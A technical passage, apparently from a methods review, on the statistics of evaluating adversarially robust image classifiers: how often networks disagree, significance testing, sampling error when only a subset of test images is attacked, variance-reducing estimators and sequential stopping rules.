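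These counts show that the same images tend to be hard for every network. The 17 networks averaged 56%. If their results had been independent, fewer than one image in 10,000 would have survived attack on all of them.

Schwinn and colleagues don't report how often pairs of networks disagree, but their counts limit the possible rates. Two networks can disagree only on mixed images, so no pair disagrees on more than 42.1% of the test set. The average over the 136 possible pairs has a tighter limit. If one network withstands the attack on an image and 16 fail, 1 × 16 = 16 pairs disagree on it. If eight withstand it and nine fail, 8 × 9 = 72 pairs disagree, the maximum. The average pair therefore disagrees on between 42.1% × 16/136 = 5% and 42.1% × 72/136 = 22% of the test images. The average would be 5% only if exactly one network differed from the other 16 on every mixed image, which is unlikely.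 If the mixed images were spread evenly from one surviving network to 16, the average would be about 16%.

Ordinary classifiers give similar results. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet networks on unaltered images and found that an average pair disagreed, with one network right and the other wrong, on 15% of images. Independent networks with the same accuracies would have disagreed on 38%. For 20 CIFAR-10 networks from an automated search over designs, with an average accuracy of 96.8%, the corresponding rates were 2.5% and 6.2%. In both cases, the networks disagreed about 40% as often as independent ones would. Applying that ratio to two robust classifiers at 56% gives a disagreement rate of about 20%, which is within the range from Schwinn and colleagues.

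*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that networks trained on adversarial examples are sensitive in similar regions of an image, even when their designs differ, and that an attack made for one often works on another. That should make them fail on the same images more often. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that more robust networks agreed less often on the class of an unaltered image. This suggests the opposite, but it bears only indirectly on *d*, because networks that disagree about the class can both be wrong. If one network mistakes a cat for a dog and another mistakes it for a frog, the image isn't discordant.

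At disagreement rates of 5% to 22%, the full CIFAR-10 test set is large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.6 to 1.3 points. At a rate of 16%, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 1.1 points, and detecting half a point would take about 50,000 images. Many published gains are smaller than that. These rates may be too high for two close variants of one defense, since the 17 networks came from different research groups and their scores under this attack ranged from 47% to 64%. Newer networks with higher robust accuracy also leave less room for disagreement. Evaluators should therefore count the images on which the two defenses they are comparing disagree.

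When nobody has published those counts, a reader can use a rule of thumb from Wang. Across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, the standard error of the difference was usually close to the standard error of a single score. This means that *d* is about *p*(1 − *p*), half the rate for independent results. A reader can therefore compare the published gain with the half-width of one model's interval, which is about 1 point on 10,000 images or 3 points on 1,000. For the 17 robust classifiers, the rule slightly overestimates disagreement on average, because *p*(1 − *p*) is 25% at their mean score and their average disagreement is at most 22%.

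### Does significance matter on a fixed test set?

When two networks are tested on the same 10,000 images with equally thorough attacks, the one with 7,050 survivors ranks above the one with 7,000 on those images, but not necessarily on untested ones. Wang accepts such a count as decisive only where the particular questions matter in themselves, as in a driving test whose questions are public or a list of famous unsolved problems.

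Repeating a test on the same images doesn't show whether the result would hold on other images. In Wang's example, one model answers a random 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers a random 52. Both always give the same answers, so every repetition produces the same scores. But each model's number of correct answers would vary with a standard deviation of 5 from one set of 100 questions to another, so a new set could easily reverse the order. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) says that leaderboards listing average scores without standard errors can lead readers to treat every gap as meaningful.

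### Significant differences and useful ones

A difference is significant if chance in the draw of images would rarely produce it, but it may still be too small to matter. With a million images and a disagreement rate of 10%, a lead of 0.1 points would usually be significant, yet the better defense would stop only one more attack in a thousand. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much computing time the new defense adds or how much it lowers ordinary accuracy.

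The interval for the difference is more informative than *p*. With 400 discordant images, the half-point gain has a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89 points, so the new network is probably better, but by less than a point. With 800 discordant images, the interval is −0.05 to 1.05 points. On 1,000 test images with a disagreement rate of 10%, it would be about −1.5 to 2.5 points. Neither of the last two results is significant, but it would be wrong to conclude from the 1,000-image result that the defenses perform equally well, because its interval includes both a substantial gain and a substantial loss.

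Showing that a difference is negligible requires a separate test with a limit chosen in advance. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022), which studies the effects of combining defenses, first tests whether a change in performance is significant. If it is, the paper uses a "two one-sided test" to check whether the change lies within preset bounds. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% interval fits inside those bounds. Suppose a team decides beforehand that a gain of less than one point doesn't justify switching defenses. With 400 discordant images, the 90% interval is 0.17 to 0.83 points, so the gain is significant but too small to justify the switch. With 800, the interval is 0.03 to 0.97 points, so the team can show that the gain is under a point but can't show at the 5% level that the new defense is better.

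None of these tests can detect a weak attack. Wang and Zhang's network had a published lead of more than ten points over the one from Mądry's group. That lead would be significant on 10,000 images at any disagreement rate, yet AutoAttack reversed the order. McNemar's test also compares only the two trained networks, so a significant result doesn't show that the lead would hold after retraining.

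## What happens to rankings when only a subset of the test images is attacked?

Attacking a few hundred or a few thousand images instead of a whole test set saves a lot of computing time. AutoAttack spends most of its time on images it can't break, so better defenses take longer to test. An image that the first of its four attacks breaks takes at most 100 gradient steps, while one that withstands all four takes 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. If a network withstands the attack on 6,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, those images alone take more than 11 million gradient steps.

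Some defenses are also slow to run. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. This should remove the attacker's change along with the noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. On one graphics processor, classifying a single CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds with DiffPure and 0.055 seconds without it. Because the defense is random, the attack averages over 20 passes at every step. A run of 100 steps therefore needs 2,000 passes, or almost six hours per image at that speed. Processing images in batches is faster, but attacking the full test set still takes about 20 times as much computation as attacking the 512 images that Nie and colleagues used.

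Certification can also be too slow to run on every test image. In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) certified classifiers that label many noisy copies of an image and return the most common label. A large enough majority proves that no small change to the image can alter the result. They used 50,000 copies per image, which took about 26 seconds with their own method. At that rate, certifying one network takes less than an hour and a half on 200 images and three days on 10,000. They trained 360 networks, covering five methods at 24 settings with three training runs each, and certified each network on 200 images.

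Wang (2026) had a single consumer graphics card and attacked a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. Even the standard tests use subsets of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 of them when they introduced AutoAttack, and RobustBench uses a fixed set of 5,000.

The last column shows how close a random subset of each size would come to the full-set score in 95% of draws, for a network that scores 60%.

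| Evaluation | Dataset | Images used | Distance from full-set score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 200 of 10,000 | up to 6.7 |
| Nie and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 512 of 10,000 | up to 4.1 |
| Croce and Hein | ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,000 | up to 3.0 |
| Wang (2026) | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 of 10,000 | up to 1.7 |
| RobustBench | ImageNet | 5,000 of 50,000 | up to 1.3 |

### When the first 1,000 images are as good as a random draw

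Some evaluators use the first 1,000 images in file order. Everyone who does this tests on the same images, so nobody needs a list of indices to repeat the test. Such a subset behaves like a random one if the file order is unrelated to how hard the images are.

CIFAR-10 comes close to this. Its test set has 1,000 images of each class, and the file mixes the classes. If the order were random, the number of images from any one class among the first 1,000 would average 100, with a standard deviation of 9. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies widely between classes, so the class mix has some effect on the score. In their results, deer did especially badly when the attacker could change every pixel slightly.

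The effect is small, though. Suppose the ten classes have robust accuracies that average 57% with a standard deviation of 15 points. The variance between classes is 0.15² = 0.0225 and the total variance per image is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.245, so class accounts for about 9% of the total. Drawing exactly 100 images from each class would remove the between-class variance and lower the standard error on 1,000 images from 1.5 points to 1.4.

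With ImageNet, the first images can be a very poor sample of the validation set, because many copies store it in one folder per class, with 50 images in each. A program that reads the folders in order gets its first 1,000 images from 20 classes, all of them fish and birds. The first 5,000 cover only 100 of the 1,000 classes. The standard-error formula doesn't apply to such a subset, because images from most classes had no chance of being selected. Counting the labels in the subset is enough to detect the problem. Wang (2026) avoided it by taking five validation images from every class.

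If the first 1,000 test images are slightly easier than the rest, scores on them will tend to be too high, and using the same images in more papers won't correct the error. With random subsets, an evaluator can draw again after seeing the result. Someone who tried ten random sets of 512 images and kept the one with the highest score would overstate robust accuracy by about 3 points on average. Choosing the images before the attack and publishing their indices prevents this.

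### The same defenses on 512 images and on the full test set

Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 25 existing defenses and their own, using the same 512 randomly chosen images each time. They listed the results beside RobustBench's scores for the same networks. Both sets of scores come from the same attack, and changing the random seed moves AutoAttack's score on the full CIFAR-10 test set by only hundredths of a point. The differences between the two sets therefore come almost entirely from which images were attacked.

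Eleven of the 25 defenses are CIFAR-10 networks tested under the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value. The table lists them in order of their score on the full test set and identifies them by first author, year and network size. "Extra" marks networks trained on additional images.

| Defense | 10,000 images | 512 images | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi 2021, large, extra | 66.58% | 68.56% | +1.98 |
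| Gowal 2021, large | 66.11% | 66.60% | +0.49 |
| Gowal 2020, large, extra | 65.88% | 66.02% | +0.14 |
| Rebuffi 2021, large | 64.25% | 64.46% | +0.21 |
| Gowal 2021, small | 63.44% | 65.24% | +1.80 |
| Gowal 2020, small, extra | 62.80% | 62.70% | −0.10 |
| Rebuffi 2021, small | 60.75% | 61.72% | +0.97 |
| Wu 2020, small, extra | 60.04% | 62.11% | +2.07 |
| Zhang 2020, small, extra | 59.64% | 59.96% | +0.32 |
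| Gowal 2020, large | 57.20% | 59.57% | +2.37 |
| Wu 2020, small | 56.17% | 59.18% | +3.01 |

Ten of the eleven scores are higher on the subset, and the average change across all eleven is an increase of 1.2 points, so these 512 images were a little easier than the test set as a whole. Five scores moved by more than 1.5 points. The standard error for a random subset of this size is about 2.1 points, so the largest shift, 3.01 points, is only 1.4 standard errors. Another random 512 images could easily have moved the scores further, or lowered them instead.

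Nie and colleagues concluded that the subset is "both efficient and effective". They gave two reasons: most scores changed by less than 1.5 points, and the relative performance of the methods stayed the same. The first is true of 16 of the 25 defenses. The second is not quite right, because four pairs changed places:

| Pair | Lead on RobustBench (points) | Lead on 512 images (points) |
|---|---|---|
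| Rebuffi 2021, small, over Wu 2020, small, extra | 0.71 | −0.39 |
| Rebuffi 2021, large, over Gowal 2021, small | 0.81 | −0.78 |
| Rony 2019 over Ding 2020 | 0.35 | −1.36 |
| Gowal 2020, large, extra, over Rebuffi 2021, large | 0.11 | −0.98 |

The last two pairs come from a second group of ten CIFAR-10 defenses, which Nie and colleagues tested under a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of a limit on the change to each pixel value. The order of the four ImageNet networks in the third group did not change.

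The three groups contain 106 pairs of defenses. All four reversals occurred among the 11 pairs whose defenses are less than a point apart on RobustBench. The subset thus preserved the broad order but was unreliable for the close comparisons that papers on new defenses often depend on.

The shifts also give a rough estimate of how often these defenses disagree. The root-mean-square difference between two defenses' shifts is 1.5 points over the 55 pairs in the first group. For a subset of 512 of the 10,000 images, the theoretical standard error of this difference is 0.974 × √(*d*/512), where *d* is the disagreement rate. Setting this equal to 0.015 gives *d* ≈ 12%. The same calculation gives about 10% for the second group. Both estimates are imprecise because they come from a single draw of images, but they lie within the range of 5% to 22% derived from the counts of Schwinn and colleagues.

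At those rates, chance should reverse about four of the 11 close pairs and about two of the other 95. Four of the close pairs did change places. With a disagreement rate of 12%, 512 images can reliably detect only differences of at least 4.3 points.

DiffPure's lead in its main CIFAR-10 result is larger than that. On the smaller network, it scored 70.64%, against 65.24% for the best earlier defense without extra data. This 5.4-point lead on 512 images is significant if the two defenses' outcomes differ on at most about 39% of them. Significance here does not show whether the attack on DiffPure was strong enough.

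### A subset score beside a published full-set score

Nie and colleagues attacked most of the rival defenses on the same 512 images as their own, so an easy subset would have raised both scores. If an evaluator instead saves time by copying the rivals' scores from RobustBench, an easy subset raises only the new defense's score. For example, the small network by Wu and colleagues without extra data scored 59.18% on the subset and 56.17% on the full test set, so this comparison would show it as 3 points more robust than itself. Ten of the eleven defenses in the first group would also exceed their own published scores.

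On ImageNet, DiffPure scored 40.93% with a standard ResNet-50. The best earlier defense that Nie and colleagues ran on the same images, by Salman and colleagues, scored 37.89%, so the gain was 3.04 points. The Salman defense scores 34.96% on RobustBench, and the gain over that score would have been 5.97 points, almost twice as large.

Copied scores can also change who wins. In the group with a limit on overall size, DiffPure's closest rival on each network was a defense by Rebuffi and colleagues that had no extra data:

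| Network | DiffPure, 512 images | Rebuffi, same 512 images | Rebuffi, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.58% | 78.32% | 78.80% |
| Large | 80.60% | 80.86% | 80.42% |

On the small network, DiffPure beats the competing defense when both are tested on the same images, but falls below that defense's published score. On the large network, DiffPure is behind on the same images but above the published score. The gaps on the subset are little more than one image out of 512, and Nie and colleagues sensibly described the methods as on par.

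The DiffPure paper did copy one rival's scores, from a paper by Bai and colleagues. Its largest reported ImageNet gain, 7.68 points on a transformer called DeiT-S, is the difference between DiffPure's 43.18% on the subset and Bai's published 35.50%. The four ImageNet defenses with both kinds of score did better on the subset by 0.71 to 2.93 points, and by 1.65 on average. If Bai's network had gained the same average, DiffPure's lead would have been about 6 points. That is still a large gain, but about 1.7 points of the reported lead may be due to the choice of images.

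The copied scores also distort the comparison between the rival defenses. Bai and colleagues reported 35.51% for their ResNet-50, slightly more than the 34.96% that RobustBench gives for Salman's. But the table by Nie and colleagues uses the subset score of 37.89% for Salman's network, which therefore appears to lead by more than 2 points.

Comparing one defense's subset score with another's full-set score adds random error, even when the subset isn't known to be easier or harder than the full set. If both defenses are tested on the same 512 images and disagree on 12% of them, the standard error of their difference, as an estimate of the full-set difference, is 1.5 points. It rises to 2.1 points if one of the scores comes from the full set instead, because the subset's difficulty then affects only the other score.

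Evaluators can avoid the error without using any computing time on attacks if published results show whether the rival network withstood the attack on each test image. They can then look up the results for the images in the subset and calculate the rival's score on those images.

### Two hundred images and a misleading ±

Lyu and colleagues had the opposite mismatch. Their version of standard randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, did worse than the original paper had reported, which could have suggested that they had trained the rival method badly. They had used 200 test images. They noticed that the original paper described a test on all 10,000, but its released code used 500. They then certified the same networks on 200, 500 and 10,000 images.

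The scores below are accuracies without an attack, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy here is the share of images for which the correct class gets a clear majority among the noisy copies. Such a score has the same sampling error as a robust accuracy. "Noise" is the strength of the noise added to the copies.

| Noise | Method | 200 images | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
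| 0.12 | Standard, original settings | 77.2% | 79.6% | 80.3% |
| 0.12 | Standard, tuned settings | 79.0% | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| 0.12 | Lyu's method | 78.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.25 | Standard, original settings | 70.7% | 72.4% | 73.7% |
| 0.25 | Standard, tuned settings | 70.6% | 75.6% | 77.2% |
| 0.25 | Lyu's method | 72.6% | 75.9% | 77.7% |

Lyu and colleagues tested the three methods at four noise levels, and all twelve scores were lower on the 200 images than on the full test set of 10,000. The drop ranged from 1.8 to 6.6 points and averaged 3.4. They put the difference at about 2 points, which fits the average drop of 2.3 points when the comparison is with 500 images. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error for 200 images is 3.2 points, so the average drop from the full test set is unsurprising, although the largest is more than two standard errors.

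The order changed as well. At a noise level of 0.12, Lyu's method was half a point behind tuned smoothing on 200 images and 0.7 points ahead on 10,000. At 0.25, standard smoothing with its original settings was 0.1 points ahead of the tuned version on 200 images but 3.5 points behind on 10,000, a gap larger than many published gains.

The reported uncertainties would not have warned a reader how far a subset score could be from the score on the full test set. For tuned smoothing at 0.25, the score on 200 images was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 over three training seeds. The score on the full test set was 77.2%, more than six standard deviations higher. The standard deviation only measures how much the score changes when the network is retrained. All three networks were tested on the same 200 images, which happened to be hard, so all three scores were too low.

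DiffPure's scores have the same limitation. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is reported as 70.64 ± 0.39%, but the sampling error on 512 images is about 2.0 points. Nie and colleagues used the same subset in every run, so the ±0.39 could include variation from the defense's random noise or from the attack, but not from the choice of images. A reader who mistakes it for the sampling error could think the test used more than 10,000 images.

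Lyu and colleagues developed a method that learns to ignore irrelevant parts of an image, and they tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures pasted onto larger backgrounds. With the largest background and a noise level of 1.0, it scored 56.3%, against 41.3% for the best alternative. That lead of 15 points, or 30 images in 200, is significant at any disagreement rate.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, by contrast, a simpler variant with a fixed mask scored 73.9% at a noise level of 0.25, slightly above the main method's 72.6%. Lyu and colleagues suggested that these images contain little irrelevant detail for their method to discard. They may be right, but the difference is fewer than three images in 200, which chance could explain.

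### A quarter of the images and a weaker attack

Wang (2026) changed the attack as well as the number of images. The CIFAR-10 tests used a fixed, uniformly drawn subset of 2,500 of the 10,000 test images, ran 40 attack steps instead of 100, and omitted FAB, the third of AutoAttack's four attacks. The resulting scores were about 0.5 points above RobustBench's. Wang measured 74.1% for the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, who had reported 73.71%.

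Wang attributes the increase to the weaker attack, which fails to break some borderline images. This is plausible, since using fewer steps and fewer attacks will rarely break more images. But the subset alone could also have caused the increase. At 70% robust accuracy, the score on a random 2,500 of the 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.8 points, so it differs from the full-set score by at least 0.5 points about half the time.

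The shared rise in scores doesn't favor either explanation, because an easy set of images raises nearly all scores. It did so for ten of the eleven defenses in the first group that Nie and colleagues tested, where the attack had stayed the same.

Running the full AutoAttack on the same 2,500 images for each network would separate the two effects. The resulting score would differ from RobustBench's only because of the subset, and from Wang's only because of the weaker attack. This test would be unnecessary if RobustBench's results were available for each image.

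Wang argues that the 0.5 points don't affect comparisons, because the existing networks and their modified versions went through the same evaluation. This is largely right for the choice of images, since much of the luck cancels, but less certain for the attack. Wang's defense replaces the last stage of an existing network with one that compares an image's features to a typical example of each class. The new stage makes abrupt decisions that give an attacker misleading gradients, so Wang also attacked smoother substitutes for it. Still, a shortened attack may miss more adversarial examples on the modified network than on the original, which would inflate the measured gain.

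The smaller gains are also near the limit of what a test on 2,500 images can detect. On CIFAR-10, the modified networks gained between 1.6 and 5.6 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two of the three gains were 0.4 and 0.8 points, or about 10 and 20 images. A lead of 10 images is significant only if the two versions disagree on at most 26 of the 2,500, and a lead of 20 only if they disagree on at most 104. Disagreement could be that low because the two versions share most of their network, but confirming this requires counting the images on which they disagree.

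## Can a few attacked images be made to say more?

An evaluator who lacks the compute to attack every test image may still have information about the images left out. Another network's results on them may be available, and running the evaluated network on unaltered images takes very little compute. A faster attack may also be feasible on the whole set. Each of these can bring an estimate closer to the full-set score, but none reduces the sampling error of the full test set itself.

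### Correcting with a reference network

Suppose a reference network has a known score on the full test set, and the evaluator attacks both it and the new network on the same subset. If the reference does 2 points better on the subset than on the full set, the subset is probably easy, and the new network's score is probably too high as well. The difference estimator subtracts the reference's shift:

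estimate = reference's full-set score + (new subset score − reference's subset score)

The only random part is the difference between the two subset scores. Its variance per image is about *d*, the disagreement rate, while the raw subset score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) per image. The correction therefore helps when

d < p(1 − p)

Two equally robust networks with independent results would disagree on a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the images, so the correction helps if they disagree on less than half that fraction. If their results have correlation ρ, they disagree on a fraction *d* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − ρ), so the correction helps if ρ > 1/2.

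Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reach the same threshold for a more general estimator, designed for tests where correct labels are expensive. They also allow subtracting only part of the shift. Subtracting half reduces the variance when ρ exceeds 1/4, and the best weight reduces it to 1 − ρ² times the original.

For a network with 63% robust accuracy and a disagreement rate of 12%, ρ is about 0.74. If the evaluator attacks 512 of 10,000 images, the full correction lowers the standard error from 2.1 percentage points to 1.5, as attacking almost twice as many images would. At a disagreement rate of 22%, the correction would barely lower the standard error.

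Two pairs from the 512-image tables by Nie and colleagues show how much depends on the reference:

| New network | Reference | Subset score | Corrected score | Full-set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2021, small | Wu 2020, small, extra | 65.24% | 63.17% | 63.44% |
| Wu 2020, small | Gowal 2020, small, extra | 59.18% | 59.28% | 56.17% |

In the first pair, both networks scored about 2 points higher on the subset than on the full set, and the correction cut the error from 1.8 points to 0.3. In the second pair, the reference network scored almost the same on both sets, so the correction barely changed the new network's 3-point error, making it slightly worse.

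The eleven defenses in that group form 110 combinations of new network and reference. The correction brought the score closer to the full-set value in only 60 of them, and the root-mean-square error fell from 1.6 points to 1.5. The theoretical gain is larger because most random subsets of this size would have shifted the raw scores more than this one did.

Using several references works better. If the evaluator subtracts the average shift of the other ten defenses, the typical error falls to 1.1 points, because the chance variation in individual references largely averages out.

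The reference's scores on the subset and the full set must come from the same attack. If the full-set score comes from a stronger attack, the correction wrongly adjusts for the difference in attack strength as if it were a difference between the images. The method also doesn't help compare the new network with the reference itself, because the estimated gap is just the difference between their subset scores, which McNemar's test already uses.

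### Sampling by class or by clean margin

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the test set into groups, attacks a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the groups. If group *h* makes up a share *W* of the test set, has robust accuracy *p* and contributes *n* attacked images, the variance of the estimate is

variance = sum over groups of W² p(1 − p) / n

Differences between groups don't appear in this formula, because the sample can no longer contain too many images from an easy group by chance. The gain is large if the groups differ a lot in robust accuracy. The ten CIFAR-10 classes probably don't differ enough for grouping by class to help much.

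The network's outputs are more useful. The logit margin is the gap between the two highest logits, which are the raw scores the network assigns to each class. A small margin on the unaltered image suggests that a small change could alter the predicted label. Images that the network misclassifies before any attack form a separate group with a robust accuracy of exactly zero, so they need no attacks.

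For example, suppose a network with 90% clean accuracy has these groups:

| Group | Share of test set | Robust accuracy | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified before the attack | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| Small margin | 30% | 20% | 200 |
| Medium margin | 30% | 75% | 200 |
| Large margin | 30% | 95% | 200 |

The overall robust accuracy is 57%. A simple random sample of 600 images estimates it with a standard error of 2.0 points. Running all 600 attacks on correctly classified images lowers the standard error to 1.8 points, and also dividing those images into groups by margin lowers it to 1.3. A simple random sample would need almost 1,400 images to do as well.

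The best allocation makes each group's number of attacks proportional to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which here gives 228, 247 and 125 attacks. That lowers the standard error by less than 0.1 points, but the evaluator would have to guess the robust accuracies beforehand.

Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by predictions of whether the model would classify them correctly. They report efficiency gains of up to tenfold over simple random sampling, but for estimating ordinary accuracy rather than robust accuracy.

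If the margin is unrelated to robustness, the estimate remains unbiased, but using the margin doesn't make it more precise. A poor allocation can do more harm. If the evaluator assumes that large-margin images are safe and attacks only a few of them, one unexpected failure among those few changes the score a lot.

When comparing two defenses, drawing a separate sample for each network loses the benefit of testing both on the same images. Because each network has its own margins, it is better to draw one sample from groups based on both networks' margins, and to attack more images from the groups where the two are likely to disagree.

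### Predicting robustness from the margin

The logit margin can also replace the attack on most images. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if its logit margin ranks images in the same order as their input margin, the size of the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every limit on the size of the attacker's change, some cutoff on the logit margin perfectly separates fragile images from robust ones.

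Their method for estimating robust accuracy has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset, for instance 500 of the 10,000 test images.
2. Estimate each image's input margin with FAB, without a limit on the size of the change, and mark the image as fragile if the result is at most 8/255.
3. Find the logit-margin cutoff that best reproduces the subset's robust accuracy.
4. Count the images in the whole test set that the network classifies correctly with a logit margin above the cutoff, and divide by 10,000.

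If consistency were perfect, the method would be extremely precise. The only uncertainty would be where the cutoff falls between two neighboring images in the subset. With a subset of 500, an average of about 20 of the 10,000 test images lie between each pair of neighbors.

Real networks are less consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measured consistency by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks in their main comparison, and between 0.74 and 0.85 for the 13 CIFAR-100 networks.

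They compared the estimates with AutoAttack's scores, using ten random subsets of each size. For most networks, the average error was below 2 points with 300 or more images. That is a modest improvement over counting how many of 300 random images withstand the attack, which gives an average error of about 2.3 points at 55% robust accuracy. The errors for some networks may be well below 2 points, but an error close to 2 points is too large to separate defenses half a point apart.

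The detection results suggest how much precision to expect from 500 images. For the small network by Rebuffi and colleagues, one of the more consistent ones, a cutoff that catches 95% of the fragile images also flags 13.87% of the robust ones, so it misclassifies roughly a tenth of the test set. Choosing the cutoff on the subset makes the two kinds of mistake cancel there, but they may not cancel on the other images. The margin rule then acts like a reference network with a disagreement rate of 10%, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, against 2.1 for the raw subset score. The difference between two such estimates would have a standard error of about 2 points if their errors were independent.

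Attacking every image would not remove all of the error, because FAB and AutoAttack don't break exactly the same images. When Ngnawé and colleagues computed robust accuracy from FAB's results on all 10,000 images, it differed from AutoAttack's by 1.3 points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. An evaluator could remove this difference by using AutoAttack's results in the second step.

The method fails for two CIFAR-10 networks, one by Ding and colleagues (τ = 0.28) and one by Xu and colleagues (τ = 0.43). A cutoff that catches 95% of their fragile images also flags more than 80% of the robust ones. Both networks were trained to enlarge the input margin, which may have weakened the link between the input margin and the logit margin. That can't be the whole explanation, because another network by Ding's group, tested under a limit on the overall length of the change, reached τ =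 0.66.

Robust accuracy does not predict which networks will fail, but τ measured on the attacked subset can help identify them, because the estimate changes little with the subset's size. Ngnawé and colleagues also trained a small additional network to predict the input margin from the classifier's internal features, which raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62. But the training required input margins for 5,000 images, ten times as many as the method was supposed to attack.

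### A cheap attack on every image

A weak attack takes less compute than the full attack, so it can be run on the whole test set. Its score is too high but has no sampling error with respect to that set. Running the full attack on a random subset gives an estimate of the excess, which is then subtracted from the score. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

For instance, the cheap attack could be the first of AutoAttack's four. Suppose it leaves 6,000 of the 10,000 images unbroken. The evaluator draws 1,000 of these at random, runs the other three attacks on them, and breaks 33. The estimated robust accuracy is

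60% × (1 − 0.033) = 58.0%

The estimate's standard error is 0.31 points, compared with 1.5 points for the full attack on 1,000 random test images. Computing it takes about a quarter of the gradient steps needed to run all four attacks on the full test set.

This is the most promising of these methods for close comparisons, but 1,000 images per network are still too few to resolve a half-point gap. If two networks had the errors in this example, the 95% interval for their difference would be ±0.9 points. Narrowing it to ±0.5 points would take about 2,200 surviving images per network, or fewer if the corrections used the same images and their errors were correlated.

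The gain depends on the faster attack being nearly as good as the full one. If the remaining attacks broke half of the images that survived the faster attack, instead of 3.3%, the standard error would rise from 0.31 to almost 0.9 points. The correction also has to be measured on the model being tested, because its size varies between models. Croce and Hein lowered the robust accuracy of 13 models by more than 10 points and that of many others by far less.

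No published evaluation appears to have used this correction for robust accuracy. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested theirs on tabular data and image classification, using easily obtained predictions in place of missing labels. They also select images for which the prediction is likely to be wrong, then reweight the results to avoid bias. An evaluator could similarly concentrate the full attack on images where a quicker attack nearly succeeded. *Sim2Val* (2025) combines a few real-world measurements with many results from a cheaper test platform. With enough results from that platform, the remaining variance approaches the same share, 1 − ρ².

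Without a correction, a fast measure can help choose which networks to test fully, but it can't settle close rankings. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) scored ten networks by how well their internal features separate the classes, without running any attack. This was about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, and the two rankings agreed with a τ of 0.82. In the published table, the two measures disagree on the order of three pairs of networks, and the networks in each pair score within about half a point of each other under AutoAttack. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten networks in a single-author preprint, but reversals are to be expected between networks with such close scores.

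### Stopping when one network is clearly ahead

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two networks is more robust could attack images in random order and stop once the answer is clear. But running an ordinary significance test after every batch produces too many false positives. With ten equal batches and a 5% threshold each time, two equally robust networks would show a "significant" difference at some point about 19% of the time.

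A valid rule can be simple. As in McNemar's test, only discordant images count, and the evaluator stops when one network leads by a fixed number of them. Suppose the better network wins a share *q* of the discordant images. The probability that the worse one reaches a lead of *k* first is

1 / ( 1 + (q/(1 − q))^k )

If *q* is 60%, a lead of 8 gives the wrong answer in under 4% of cases and takes 37 discordant images on average. At a disagreement rate of 10%, this *q* corresponds to a true difference of 2 points, and the evaluator has to attack about 370 images on average. A test with a fixed number of images would need about twice as many for the same error rate. If the true difference is half a point, *q* falls to 52.5%. The evaluator then needs a lead of 30, which takes about 5,400 images on average and sometimes more than the test set contains.

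The rule also assumes that one network is better by the chosen amount. Two equally robust networks still reach a lead of 8 after 64 discordant images on average, and the rule then picks a winner by chance. To allow for a tie, the evaluator has to set a maximum number of images in advance and call the comparison undecided if neither network reaches the required lead within it.

The closest published method uses formal verification instead of attacks. In *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024) ran a race among candidate networks to find the most robust one, dropping those that fell clearly behind before checking them on every image. Their method was 108 times faster for 31 MNIST networks and 42 times faster for 27 CIFAR-10 networks than verifying every network on the complete test set. Large savings are easiest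 when many candidates are clearly worse than the best. Two defenses half a point apart in robust accuracy would both stay in the race for thousands of images.

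## How much do random starts matter, and how many restarts are enough?

Repeating an attack from new random points changes the scores of ordinary networks very little. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks, including the CIFAR-10 network whose score varied by 0.016 points between seeds. The table compares the spread between seeds with the sampling error from the binomial formula.

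| Network | Images | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Sampling error (points) | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, CIFAR-10, limit per pixel value | 10,000 | 62.82% | 0.016 | 0.48 | 11.8 |
| Rebuffi, CIFAR-10, limit on overall length | 10,000 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 0.41 | 15.1 |
| Wu, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 28.84% | 0.018 | 0.45 | 6.6 |
| Salman, ImageNet | 5,000 | 25.31% | 0.010 | 0.61 | 1.6 |

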